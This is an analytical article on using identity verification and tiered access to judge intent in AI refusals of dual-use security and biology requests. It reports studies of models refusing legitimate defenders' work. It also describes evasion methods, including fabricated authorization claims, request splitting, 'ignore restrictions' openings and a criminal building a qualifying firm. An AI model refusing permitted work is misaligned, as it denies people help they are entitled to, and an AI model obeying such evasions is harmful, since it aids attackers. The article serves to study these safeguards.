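# Identity verification and tiered access as evidence of intent in AI refusal decisions

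## Why the wording of a request does not show intent

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests where an answer could help someone break into a computer, make a weapon or do other serious harm. This hinders honest work in computer security and biology, because people who defend against attacks or diseases need much of the same knowledge as people who want to cause them. Since 2026, several developers have therefore begun checking that people and organizations are who they claim to be (identity verification), reviewing the work they do, and answering more of these requests for approved accounts (tiered access). They reason that a verified identity can be evidence of a sender's intent, and that the text of a request is often poor evidence of it.

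### The same request from two senders

A request to scan a private codebase for the flaws on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications, may be legitimate defensive testing or the first step of a breach (Linder, Segal and colleagues, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, 2026). The same sentence could come from a developer at the company that owns the code, who wants to fix the flaws, or from an intruder who has copied the code from the company's server and wants a way in, and the same reply would satisfy both.

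Such a request is dual-use, meaning that its answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Dual-use requests also arise outside security. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. This is an ordinary question in immunology, but someone could also have split a request that the model would refuse into a series of ordinary questions, including this one.

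A model can wrongly turn the developer away or wrongly give the intruder the list. The first error is a false refusal (many papers call it over-refusal), in which a model refuses, or an automatic filter blocks, a request with a legitimate purpose. The second is harmful compliance, an answer that helps a user who intends harm.

Now suppose that the decision depends on the text alone. Let *r* be the probability that the model refuses this particular sentence. The developer then meets a false refusal with probability *r*, and the intruder gets help with probability 1 − *r*. The two numbers add up to 1 whatever rule the model follows. A rule that always refuses fails every developer, a rule that always answers helps every intruder, and a coin toss does half of each. A more careful reading of the sentence cannot lower the sum, since nothing in the sentence differs between the two people who sent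 it. This is the refusal trade-off: with the same information, fewer false refusals mean more harmful compliance, and the reverse. (How many errors of each kind follow in practice also depends on how many senders are malicious, which a later section works through in numbers.)

The wording of a request can still be useful. Linder and colleagues describe a series of requests that starts with checking the same codebase for syntax errors, then moves to scanning it for vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, and finally finding live targets and attacking them. Few defenders have any use for that last step. Their framework rates each request by how much of an attack the reply would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the reply supplies, how much it helps defense, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. If legitimate users rarely ask for something, a request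 for it may hint at malice. But Linder and colleagues concede that, in general, nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request. The framework helps a developer choose a point on the trade-off and apply it consistently, but it does not distinguish between the two people with the codebase.

Some models could also make better use of a request's wording. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. Each task came in three versions with different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control. Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the harmless and the most sensitive targets, with a gap of 78.7 percentage points in its refusal rates, although six other models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more of the harmless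 prompts than earlier versions of Opus did, but no more of the sensitive ones. Such a model could refuse fewer harmless prompts without letting through more sensitive ones. (Nobody had judged which of the sensitive prompts actually deserved a refusal, so the gap measures attention to the topic and is little evidence about intent.) Once a model has used all the information in the wording, it can reduce false refusals only by letting through more harmful requests, and it faces this trade-off from the start when two requests are worded identically.

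### What a claim inside the prompt adds

The obvious remedy is to let users explain themselves. A security tester could add "I am authorized to test this", meaning that the system's owner has given permission to test or analyze it.

Anyone can copy a statement that makes a request look legitimate. Such a statement helps to tell honest senders from dishonest ones only if honest senders make it more often. If a model acted on it, attackers would learn that it works and add it to their requests. The statement would then no longer separate the two groups, and the model would be answering the attackers. Wybitul extends the point to the whole conversation. The user supplies all of it, including the chat history, so an adversary can fabricate all of it.

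In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) played a malicious user who claimed to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test the login process on one of Wikipedia's servers. The agent refused because it could verify neither the job nor the permission. The claim was false, so the refusal was correct, but a real Wikipedia engineer who sent the same message would have given the agent the same grounds to refuse. Jones and colleagues see no solution within the conversation, because agents become useless to professionals if they refuse all testing of live systems and invite misuse if they take the user's word.

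Current assistants do seem to discount unsupported claims about themselves. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim. Abbas and Xu conclude that authenticated identity has to come from a component outside the dialogue.

Refusals are less consistent in security work. Jones and colleagues cite earlier reports, one of them by Anthropic, in which agents either refused nothing or were easily persuaded that they were doing legitimate testing. Linder and colleagues show two requests for identical actions that differ only in their opening words. Three leading models refused the version that announced a malicious purpose and carried out the other, so this kind of safeguard stops only attackers who disclose their intent.

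The same reliance on surface cues appears in the tests that Jones and colleagues ran on eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time when a harmless practice server carried the web address of a real site. It never refused when the researchers had placed realistic vulnerable pages inside real production websites, and six of the eight models refused at most 5% of those tasks. So a description of the target, like a description of the sender, can mislead a model into refusing a harmless request or helping with a harmful one.

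### The "Defensive Refusal Bias" study

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that even true statements of authorization were associated with more refusals. They studied 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned contest, so every refusal in the data was a false refusal.

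To find refusals, Campbell and colleagues searched replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for stock phrases: statements of inability, apologies followed by a denial, references to policies, and warnings about misuse. They counted flat denials, denials with an explanation and evasive generic advice as refusals. They also sorted the prompts using two keyword lists. One contained signs of authorization, such as "blue team" (security jargon for the defending side), "authorized" or the name of the competition, and the other contained eleven words that attackers use, including "exploit" and "payload".

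| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| With a stated authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a stated authorization | 11.6% |
| Prompts with a stated authorization, after rewording removed it | 13.7% |
| With offensive terms | 30.5% |
| Without offensive terms | 11.2% |
| With offensive terms and a stated authorization | 50.0% |
| With offensive terms and no stated authorization | 28.7% |

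Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. Refusal rates varied even more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points), 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, and none of those about reading logs.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why stating an authorization might backfire. The justification may itself signal that the request is sensitive, or the models may have learned that people who try to trick them often pose as security researchers, so the claim now counts against whoever makes it. The second explanation fits well with how easily such claims can be copied. It is also more plausible if honest users seldom state their authorization, and the published percentages imply that only about 5 or 6% of these prompts included one. If attackers make such claims more often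 than that, a model is right to treat them as a mild warning sign, though this makes it more likely to refuse the few honest users who make them.

Single words appear to explain only some of the refusals in the study. Campbell and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor given only the offensive terms and authorization signals scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827. Refused prompts also tended to be close in meaning to other refused prompts. The models seem to refuse what resembles harmful content, and a defender's questions resemble it because they concern the same attacks.

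The figures come from 2024 models, which several newer generations have since replaced. The refusal labels are also rough. Three of the authors checked 200 replies by hand, and the automatic detector agreed with their majority verdict 80.0% of the time. It labeled 50.0% of the replies as refusals, while the humans labeled 35.0%. Campbell and colleagues infer that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this is doubtful. The sample cannot be typical of the dataset, because the detector flagged half the replies in the sample but only 12.2% in the dataset. The reported figures also imply that the detector missed refusals in about 5 of every 100 replies it did not flag. If these error rates held across the whole dataset, the missed refusals and false alarms would roughly cancel out.

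The comparisons between groups may be unreliable because the detector counts phrases such as "potentially malicious" as signs of refusal, and a helpful explanation of malware may well contain them. This could inflate the refusal figures for the tasks and terms that look worst. The list of authorization signals is also broad. It includes "our network" and "defender", and "defender" would match a question about Microsoft's antivirus program.

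The comparison of 21.8% with 11.6% is also observational. The students chose when to mention their role, and they may have done so when their requests already looked like attacks. The rewording test was meant to settle this, but Campbell and colleagues reworded only the prompts that the models had refused, so the refusal rate could not rise. They also did not resend the original prompts. Models' responses vary between attempts, so some of the refused prompts might have gone through unchanged. In the one example they print, the reworded prompt still mentions a "cybersecurity challenge", so some of the context remained. The percentages also imply that the 50.0% figure comes from only about ten prompts. The study is decent evidence that a true claim did not reliably help these defenders, but much weaker evidence that the claim itself caused refusals.

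### How newer models treat a stated role

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing four small models on 1,000 prompts from a public collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Each model received the prompts with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer" or a statement that the user worked for a national supreme court. The prompts were otherwise identical and the models ran with random variation switched off, so the opening caused the difference in refusals.

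Claims of legal authority raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20, and the increase was statistically significant for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. But Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without any claim, and that number changed little with one. In Gemma and Apertus, the polite professional introduction caused more refusals than an opening that told the model to ignore its restrictions. Kucherenko and colleagues then tested the models on 1,652 paragraphs from real criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. On the English versions, the supreme-court claim raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it. These models are small enough to run on an office computer, so the results may not apply to large commercial ones.

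In a smaller test within RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to describe the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher at a regulated institution. On harmless protein targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 41.7% under the neutral instructions to 61.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 91.7% to 100%. The test used only twelve prompts with five attempts each, so a change in two or three prompts could account for Sonnet's whole rise. Weidener and colleagues describe Sonnet's confidence intervals as separate, but the ones they report (30.1 to 54.3% and 49.0 to 72.9%) overlap. The results are therefore better evidence that the claimed credentials did not lower refusals than that they raised them. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused almost nothing under the neutral instructions,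 so the test could not show whether credentials would lower their refusals.

Both Claude models refused every attempt on the more sensitive targets under every set of instructions. Most of these refusals came as blocked content from Anthropic's service. Weidener and colleagues interpret the blocks as a sign of a filter that acts on the topic before the model considers the prompt. If they are right, those requests would have been blocked even if the model had been willing to believe the researcher's account.

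Models can change their answers according to the role a user claims. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, compared replies to the same cases written from the position of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Across 35,055 replies, the models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of those to caregivers and patients and 66% of those to clinicians. The models were also less likely to describe themselves as unqualified to give medical advice when replying to clinicians (6% against 14%). These are differences in caution, and the study did not measure refusals. But a patient who wrote as a clinician would presumably have received the less cautious reply.

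So stating a role may make a model more or less likely to refuse, or have no effect, depending on the model and the subject. An honest professional cannot count on the statement to help, and when it does help, it helps an impostor equally.

### Evidence from the account

If the text of a request does not show intent, a developer can look for evidence of it in the account that sent the request. Wybitul's proposal combines safety classifiers with access tiers, and the programs of 2026 use versions of both. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or replies and blocks or flags some of them. An access tier is a level of permission that determines which of an account's requests may be answered.

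In Wybitul's scheme, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk, and the developer decides what proof each category requires. Basic biology might require none, laboratory protocols for gene editing might require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins might require a certificate in biosafety. When the classifier detects that a reply falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has supplied the required proof and, if so, lets the reply through. Otherwise, it can refuse and tell the user which check would give access or, in doubtful cases, answer and keep a closer record. Wybitul presented the scheme as a conceptual framework and had not tested it.

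With identity verification and tiered access, a developer and an intruder with a stolen codebase can still send the same request, but the system can also check whether the sender's account is approved, which the sender cannot change by typing. It can then answer the developer and refuse the intruder, provided that an approved account is harder for the intruder to get.

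## What a verified credential is evidence of

How much an approved account reveals about its holder depends on what the developer checked before approving it. Most checks rely on credentials, meaning checkable proofs of some attribute, such as a passport, a professional certificate or a business registration. A check may help to establish any of five things:

- identity: who the person or organization is
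- work: what they do professionally, or have done
- authorization: whether the owner of a particular system has given them permission to test it
- intent: what they mean to do with the answer to the present request
- accountability: whether anyone could trace misuse to them and punish it

A developer deciding whether to answer a dual-use request mainly wants to know the user's intent, which no document proves. An authority issues a passport or certificate long before the holder types the request, and the holder's plans can change in the meantime. The facts that a credential does prove can also mislead the developer about intent. A security tester may have a bank's permission to attack its website but plan to sell what she finds. Another may have no bad intent but attack a server outside his contract because he mistyped an address.

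### How firmly a check establishes identity

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the current standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides identity checking into three steps. The checker collects enough documents and details to single out one person, confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, and then confirms that the documents belong to the applicant. The standard grades the result by identity assurance level (IAL).

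| Level | What the applicant goes through | What NIST designed it to limit |
|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | Nothing that links the account to a real person | (no stated aim) |
| IAL1 | A check of basic details, such as name, date of birth and a government number, against reliable records | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | More documents, and stricter checks that they belong to the applicant | Targeted attacks, simple forgeries, stolen documents, simple deception of staff |
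| IAL3 | A session on site with a trained agent, who also records a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | Advanced forgery, theft and deception, and later denial by the applicant |

Stricter levels can also turn away more honest applicants. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* makes matching an applicant's face to a photograph optional at IAL1, and lists reducing rejections of legitimate users as one aim of the flexibility at that level.

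AI developers mostly check people remotely. Anthropic, for example, asks individuals who want fewer restrictions on security work to show a physical government ID, and may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. A careful remote check might meet IAL2, but it cannot meet IAL3, which requires the applicant to appear on site.

Even IAL3 would not answer the developer's main question. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues excludes decisions about whether a person is suitable for a service or entitled to it. A convicted fraudster who presents his own passport correctly passes at every level, because he is who he claims to be. The standard also covers only human beings, so a developer that admits companies has to separately check each company's registration and the applicant's right to act for it.

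Verifying identity supports accountability fairly directly. One reason Temoshok and colleagues give for checking identity is to hold someone accountable for high-risk actions, such as changing how fast a dam releases water. Investigators who know which operator opened the gates can ask her why, although her name alone does not show her reason.

### What Anthropic asks of red teams

A red team attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026 version) offers such teams a tier called Red Team Access, which covers authorized attacks on live systems and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Only organizations can apply, and the evidence they need depends on the kind of organization.

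An established testing firm needs one item in its own name. This can be a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalog of known software flaws), authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an international association of teams that respond to security incidents), or accreditation from a scheme such as CREST or CHECK, which assess security testing companies.

A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

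A company's own red team must name its leader, give its approximate size, and document the company's security program, for instance with an audit certificate or a bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The company must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also show its competence through certified members, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted internal report. Government teams face similar requirements but don't have to document a security program.

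Anthropic does not explain what each item is supposed to establish, so the sorting in this table is an interpretation.

| Evidence | Identity | Work | Authorization | Intent | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business registration and the applicant's photo ID | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Credit for finding a vulnerability | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Testing accreditation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
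| Certified staff | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Redacted test report or contract | No | Yes | For one past test | No | No |
| Confirmation that each test has advance authorization | No | No | As a promise | No | Partly |

Most of the evidence concerns the applicant's work and shows that they are a competent tester. It shows more than a claim in a prompt could, mainly because Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, such as a public registry or the website of the body that issued a certificate. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

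The evidence of authorization is weak. In-house and government teams confirm that they authorize tests as a general practice, but they do so before most of the tests exist, so Anthropic is relying on a promise. Testing firms mostly attack other people's systems, yet the list of documents they must submit doesn't include even this confirmation. A redacted report or contract suggests that some client once allowed a test, but the redaction may remove the details a reviewer would need to check with that client. Firms need separate approval before they use Claude on work for customers. For that approval, Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and which company officer takes responsibility, but it doesn't ask for evidence of any customer's permission. The program's terms may well require such permission, but a firm could break them even if all its application documents were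 true.

A developer could try to check authorization for each target. Anthropic already asks customers who use Claude through a cloud provider to run a command showing that they administer their cloud account, and a similar test could show that a user controls the server they want to attack. Control is imperfect evidence of permission, because an intruder who has taken over a server also controls it, and an outside tester with a valid contract often lacks control. But it would be much more relevant than a certificate the tester earned years ago.

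Anthropic's rules consider intent in a more limited way, by prohibiting any request with stated malicious intent at every tier. This stops approved users who say they mean harm, but the tests by Linder and colleagues showed how easily a sender can leave that statement out.

### Selection and deterrence

Credentials can still provide indirect evidence of intent through selection, because malicious people may hold them less often than honest people do. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio, the share of legitimate users who have the credential divided by the share of malicious users who have it. Suppose 40% of the legitimate people who ask for exploits work at accredited firms, and 2% of the malicious ones do. The ratio is then 20, which makes accreditation fairly strong evidence of good intent. At a ratio of 1, the credential carries no information about intent. The real ratios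 are hard to measure, because malicious users who pass the check have a strong incentive to look honest afterwards.

Verification can also deter people whose bad intent no check has revealed, because a user who has given a real name risks punishment for misuse. A calculating user refrains when *pL* is greater than *g*, where *g* is the gain from misuse, *L* is the loss the user would suffer for it, and *p* is the user's estimate of the probability of that loss. For *p* to be high, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to the account and connect the account to the person. Anthropic keeps the data of most approved customers so that it can watch for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. Losing the account may matter little to someone who has already got what they wanted from it. A large *L* usually requires an employer, a professional body or a court that is willing and able to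 act.

Wybitul relies on both deterrence and selection. The identity checks in his scheme, which he estimates would cost under $2 per user, serve mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. He wants to require professional certificates for access to the riskiest knowledge because they show an ability to handle sensitive material responsibly. This argument from selection holds only if the certificates are harder to get for people who would misuse the knowledge.

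### When a signal separates honest from dishonest users

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition for this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using a model of hiring. Employers in the model cannot observe how productive an applicant is, so they look at education instead. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Getting an amount of education *y* takes money, time and effort worth *y* for the less productive group and *y*/2 for the more productive group. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

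A less productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\* if he gets the education and 1 if he doesn't, so he skips it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes no one more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice at every threshold, and employers would learn nothing from it.

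Applied to access, the model implies that a credential can separate honest from malicious users only if getting it is a greater burden for the malicious ones. This holds when both groups gain equally from access, as both groups of workers gain equally from the higher wage. But an attacker who expects to extort a hospital may gain far more from an exploit than a student does, in which case a somewhat greater burden will not keep him out. The burden of getting the credential has to outweigh the value of access for the attacker but not for the honest user.

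Spence also notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability and not another. Certificates in offensive security are an example. Able testers pass the exams more easily, so the certificate signals skill, but an able criminal passes as easily as an able defender. Requiring a certificate may still keep out unskilled attackers, who perhaps have the most to gain from a model's help. Among skilled people, it is weak evidence of intent.

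A credit for reporting a vulnerability comes closer to meeting the condition. An honest researcher reports flaws as part of her work, but a criminal who reports one gives up the chance to exploit or sell it, because the software's maker can then fix it. The criminal loses most by reporting a serious flaw, but Anthropic's list specifies only that the credit be recent, so an attacker could report a minor flaw in an obscure program and keep the valuable ones.

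Evidence that accumulates through ordinary business has a similar advantage. A firm that has served clients for years can easily show its existing registration, references and test reports, which an impostor would have to create for the purpose. The requirement that a small firm's registration be a year old delays impostors, but a patient criminal can wait, or perhaps buy an old company. The advantage disappears when a dishonest person works inside a real firm and can use its record.

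Nearly anyone can get a passport, so holding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of intent. Attaching a passport to an account is stronger evidence, because only malicious users have to fear that investigators will use it, and that fear deters some of them from applying. This deterrence depends on a real risk of punishment, and it weakens if attackers can use someone else's documents.

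Anthropic requires organizations with Red Team Access to have background checks in place, and these are a different kind of evidence. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can acquire, from indices, which they cannot change, and he lists criminal records among the things an employer might look at. Someone convicted of computer crime cannot remove the conviction through effort, so a clean record is hard for people with convictions to fake. However, offenders who were never caught also have clean records.

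A credential's value as a signal can change. In Spence's model, employers keep revising their beliefs as they see how the people they hired turn out, and an equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this experience keeps confirming. When a developer starts to grant access based on a credential, the credential becomes more valuable to attackers, and more of them will try to get it. A likelihood ratio estimated before the program began would therefore probably overstate how well the credential distinguishes legitimate users from attackers afterwards.

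Stricter requirements do not always help. In Spence's example, raising the education threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 keeps out nobody new and only makes the more productive workers get more education. Similarly, once existing requirements deter the impostors whom paperwork can deter, more paperwork only adds work for legitimate applicants.

### One request in four situations

Suppose a model receives four requests to find a way past a server's login page and write code that proves it works. The requests are worded identically except for the server's address.

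The first request comes from a tester at an accredited firm, and a contract with the server's owner covers the test. The evidence about her identity, work and accountability is good, and she has both permission and honest intent. A developer that trusts the firm's credentials correctly answers her.

A week later she sends the same request about a server that the contract does not cover. She may have followed a weakness into the network of one of the client's suppliers, or she may be looking for something to steal. Her credentials are still valid because they apply to her and her firm, but permission is limited to a particular system and period. Only a check of this target could reveal that she lacks permission, and even that would not show whether she was overzealous or trying to steal. Accountability helps more here than further proof of skill would, because she knows that a complaint from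 the supplier could be traced to her account.

The third request comes from a self-taught student who runs the server on an old computer at home to learn how such attacks work. Her intent is harmless, and as the owner she needs nobody's permission. She can prove who she is, so a developer could hold her to account, but she has no evidence of professional work. Anthropic admits individuals only to its defensive tier, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, while exploit development requires Red Team Access. If the developer treats her request as exploit development, she receives a false refusal however honest she is. Spence points out that evidence may never contradict beliefs about people who stay out of a market. Similarly, a developer that never admits students like her gets no chance to find out how few of them, if any, would misuse the access.

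The fourth application comes from a criminal who has registered a company and waited a year. He has a website that advertises security testing, two employees with genuine certificates, and a redacted report from a job he did for a friend's business. On paper, the company meets Anthropic's requirements for a small firm, though Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee approval, and a reviewer might notice how little business the company does. None of the documents is forged, so better forgery checks would not help. He did have to wait, pay wages and use a traceable name, which would deter many criminals, but not one who expects a large enough gain or lives where nobody will prosecute him.

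A developer that judges by credentials gets the contracted test right but may get the other three requests wrong. If it required proof of permission for each target, it could also refuse the tester who goes beyond her contract and answer the student. The criminal would fail that check unless he had taken over the server or persuaded someone to sign the permission.

Biology lacks even this partial remedy, because there is usually no owner who could authorize a question about a virus. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted biological questions by risk to test which ones models refuse. They recommend opening an intermediate category, which includes general methods of virus engineering, to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. Among the main obstacles they list "the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity", along with shared credentials,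 uneven oversight, limited capacity for monitoring, and spoofing. They don't measure the difficulty of verifying intent, but their recommendations are consistent with it. For the most dangerous category, such as detailed help with getting around the screening of DNA orders, they would have models refuse everyone except specially vetted researchers who test the safeguards. Even a genuine scientific credential does not ordinarily provide enough assurance when one mistake could be catastrophic.

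### Why an age check is different

Some rules depend only on a fact that a document can establish. If a developer restricts certain content to adults, a genuine ID that belongs to the user shows whether they are at least 18. The developer does not need to infer the user's plans.

ChatGPT currently has a rule of this kind. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported on October 7, 2026, in *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式*, that OpenAI automatically moves accounts it judges to belong to minors into a teen version, even if the user gave a date of birth when signing up. The teen version cuts back on violent, sexual and romantic role-play, among other things. In August, Constantin (2026) had described the rollout in *ChatGPT for Teens*, including a ban on romantic language and on any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

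OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether a user is a minor from the age of the account, the hours and patterns of use, and the user's stated age. An adult with a teenager's habits may therefore be given the teen version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the adult can leave it by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. A selfie can presumably support only an estimate of age, so it leaves some doubt about people close to 18. A genuine ID removes that doubt, but no document could remove doubt about a security tester's intentions.

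Age is also one of Spence's examples of an index, since it changes but not at the person's discretion. A 15-year-old cannot become 18 by studying harder or setting up a company, and can only borrow or forge proof of age. An adult remains an adult, so one good check lasts for life. But a tester can lose her job, finish a contract or change her mind the day after a developer approves her.

The age of 18 is a stand-in for maturity, and some 17-year-olds are more mature than some adults. OpenAI accepted that imprecision when it wrote its age rule. A developer could make a similar rule for security work and decide that accredited firms may have exploits, and an accreditation would then fully satisfy the rule. But the developer would have made that rule to keep exploits from people who would misuse them, and the tester who attacks a supplier's server without permission satisfies it too.

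Proof of age also does not oblige a developer to allow anything. In January, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content and that one of its executives expected the new mode in the first quarter of the year (*OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release*, 2026). By September, OpenAI had postponed the mode several times and it had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). Adults who proved their age could leave the teen version, but ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for them, as for everyone else.

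## Programs and contracts that grant wider access

The idea of giving some people access to more of a model's abilities than others predates the programs of 2026. In *Structured Access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers can run a model on their own computers and let people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. This is an alternative to both publishing the model for anyone to download and keeping it private. Verifying users makes sense only under such an arrangement, because a developer cannot withdraw permission from someone who runs a private copy.

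*Asymmetry by Design* (June 2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied a similar idea to computer security under the name "differential access". The paper sets out three schemes. Under "Promote Access", developers spread lower-risk capabilities as widely as they can. Under "Manage Access", they give users riskier capabilities based on who the users are and what they need. Under "Deny by Default", they withhold the most dangerous capabilities from everyone except a few chosen defenders.

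OpenAI began in February 2026 with an approach close to Manage Access, and Anthropic began in April with one closer to Deny by Default. By the end of the year, both companies had similar tiers.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described the program as a pilot that would speed up defensive work while baseline safeguards applied to all users. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and called its safeguards a precaution. It also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defense.

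Under the program, individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer safeguards on security tasks, and a limited set of organizations worked with OpenAI on models that refused fewer requests.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI argued that the risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access, as well as on the model. It wanted to decide who gets access by "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and to automate them over time, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to extend the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

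The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less security work. It could also help with reverse engineering, working out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and warned that it might restrict use where it could see little of what customers were doing.

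OpenAI was now widening access both by relaxing the safety classifiers around its ordinary models for approved accounts and by training separate, more permissive models. Relaxing a classifier doesn't change the model's training, so the model may still refuse an approved user's request. A more permissive model refuses fewer of these requests, which makes it more useful to professionals but more dangerous if someone misuses it.

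The highest tiers also required more human judgment than the talk of objective criteria suggested. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that individuals could verify themselves on a web page, but enterprise teams applied through an OpenAI account representative. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, described the individual check, which used a photo of a government ID processed by the company Persona, and found the announcement "difficult to follow". Passing the check reduced friction on existing models, but anyone who wanted GPT-5.4-Cyber had to request it separately and provide further proof of being a defender.

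On May 7 OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. This brought the number of access levels to three: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because it had trained the new model mainly to be more permissive.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to illustrate the access levels. The first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a script that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The second asked the model to use that exploit to run a command on a live server. GPT-5.5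 with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and tested it on the local server.

OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it wanted the levels to work, not how often they worked that way. Neither request mentioned permission from the server's owner, so the only evidence available to GPT-5.5-Cyber was the account's approval.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

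By June, Trusted Access for Cyber had become the access rules for Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. OpenAI later divided it into two tiers above the default, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks. Blue changes how ordinary models respond, while Red does this for more models and also gives access to the specially trained ones.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed permissions that differed by model, with the tightest limits on the newest models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models. On GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of that generation, and on the GPT-6.1 models, Blue reduces refusals only if the user's organization also has Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue has no effect and the user needs Red.

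These rules can change within days. In a version of its help page from about November 21, OpenAI still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers and said it was working on extending them to Blue. Nine days later, Blue users in Red-approved organizations had them. OpenAI does not explain why it made their access depend on their employer's approval. One plausible reason is that an organization with Red has already passed stronger verification and has tighter controls on its accounts, so its Blue users are a safer group to start with.

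Of the specially trained models, GPT-5.6 Cyber is available to every organization with Red, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. GPT-5.5-Cyber is available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) on February 1, 2027.

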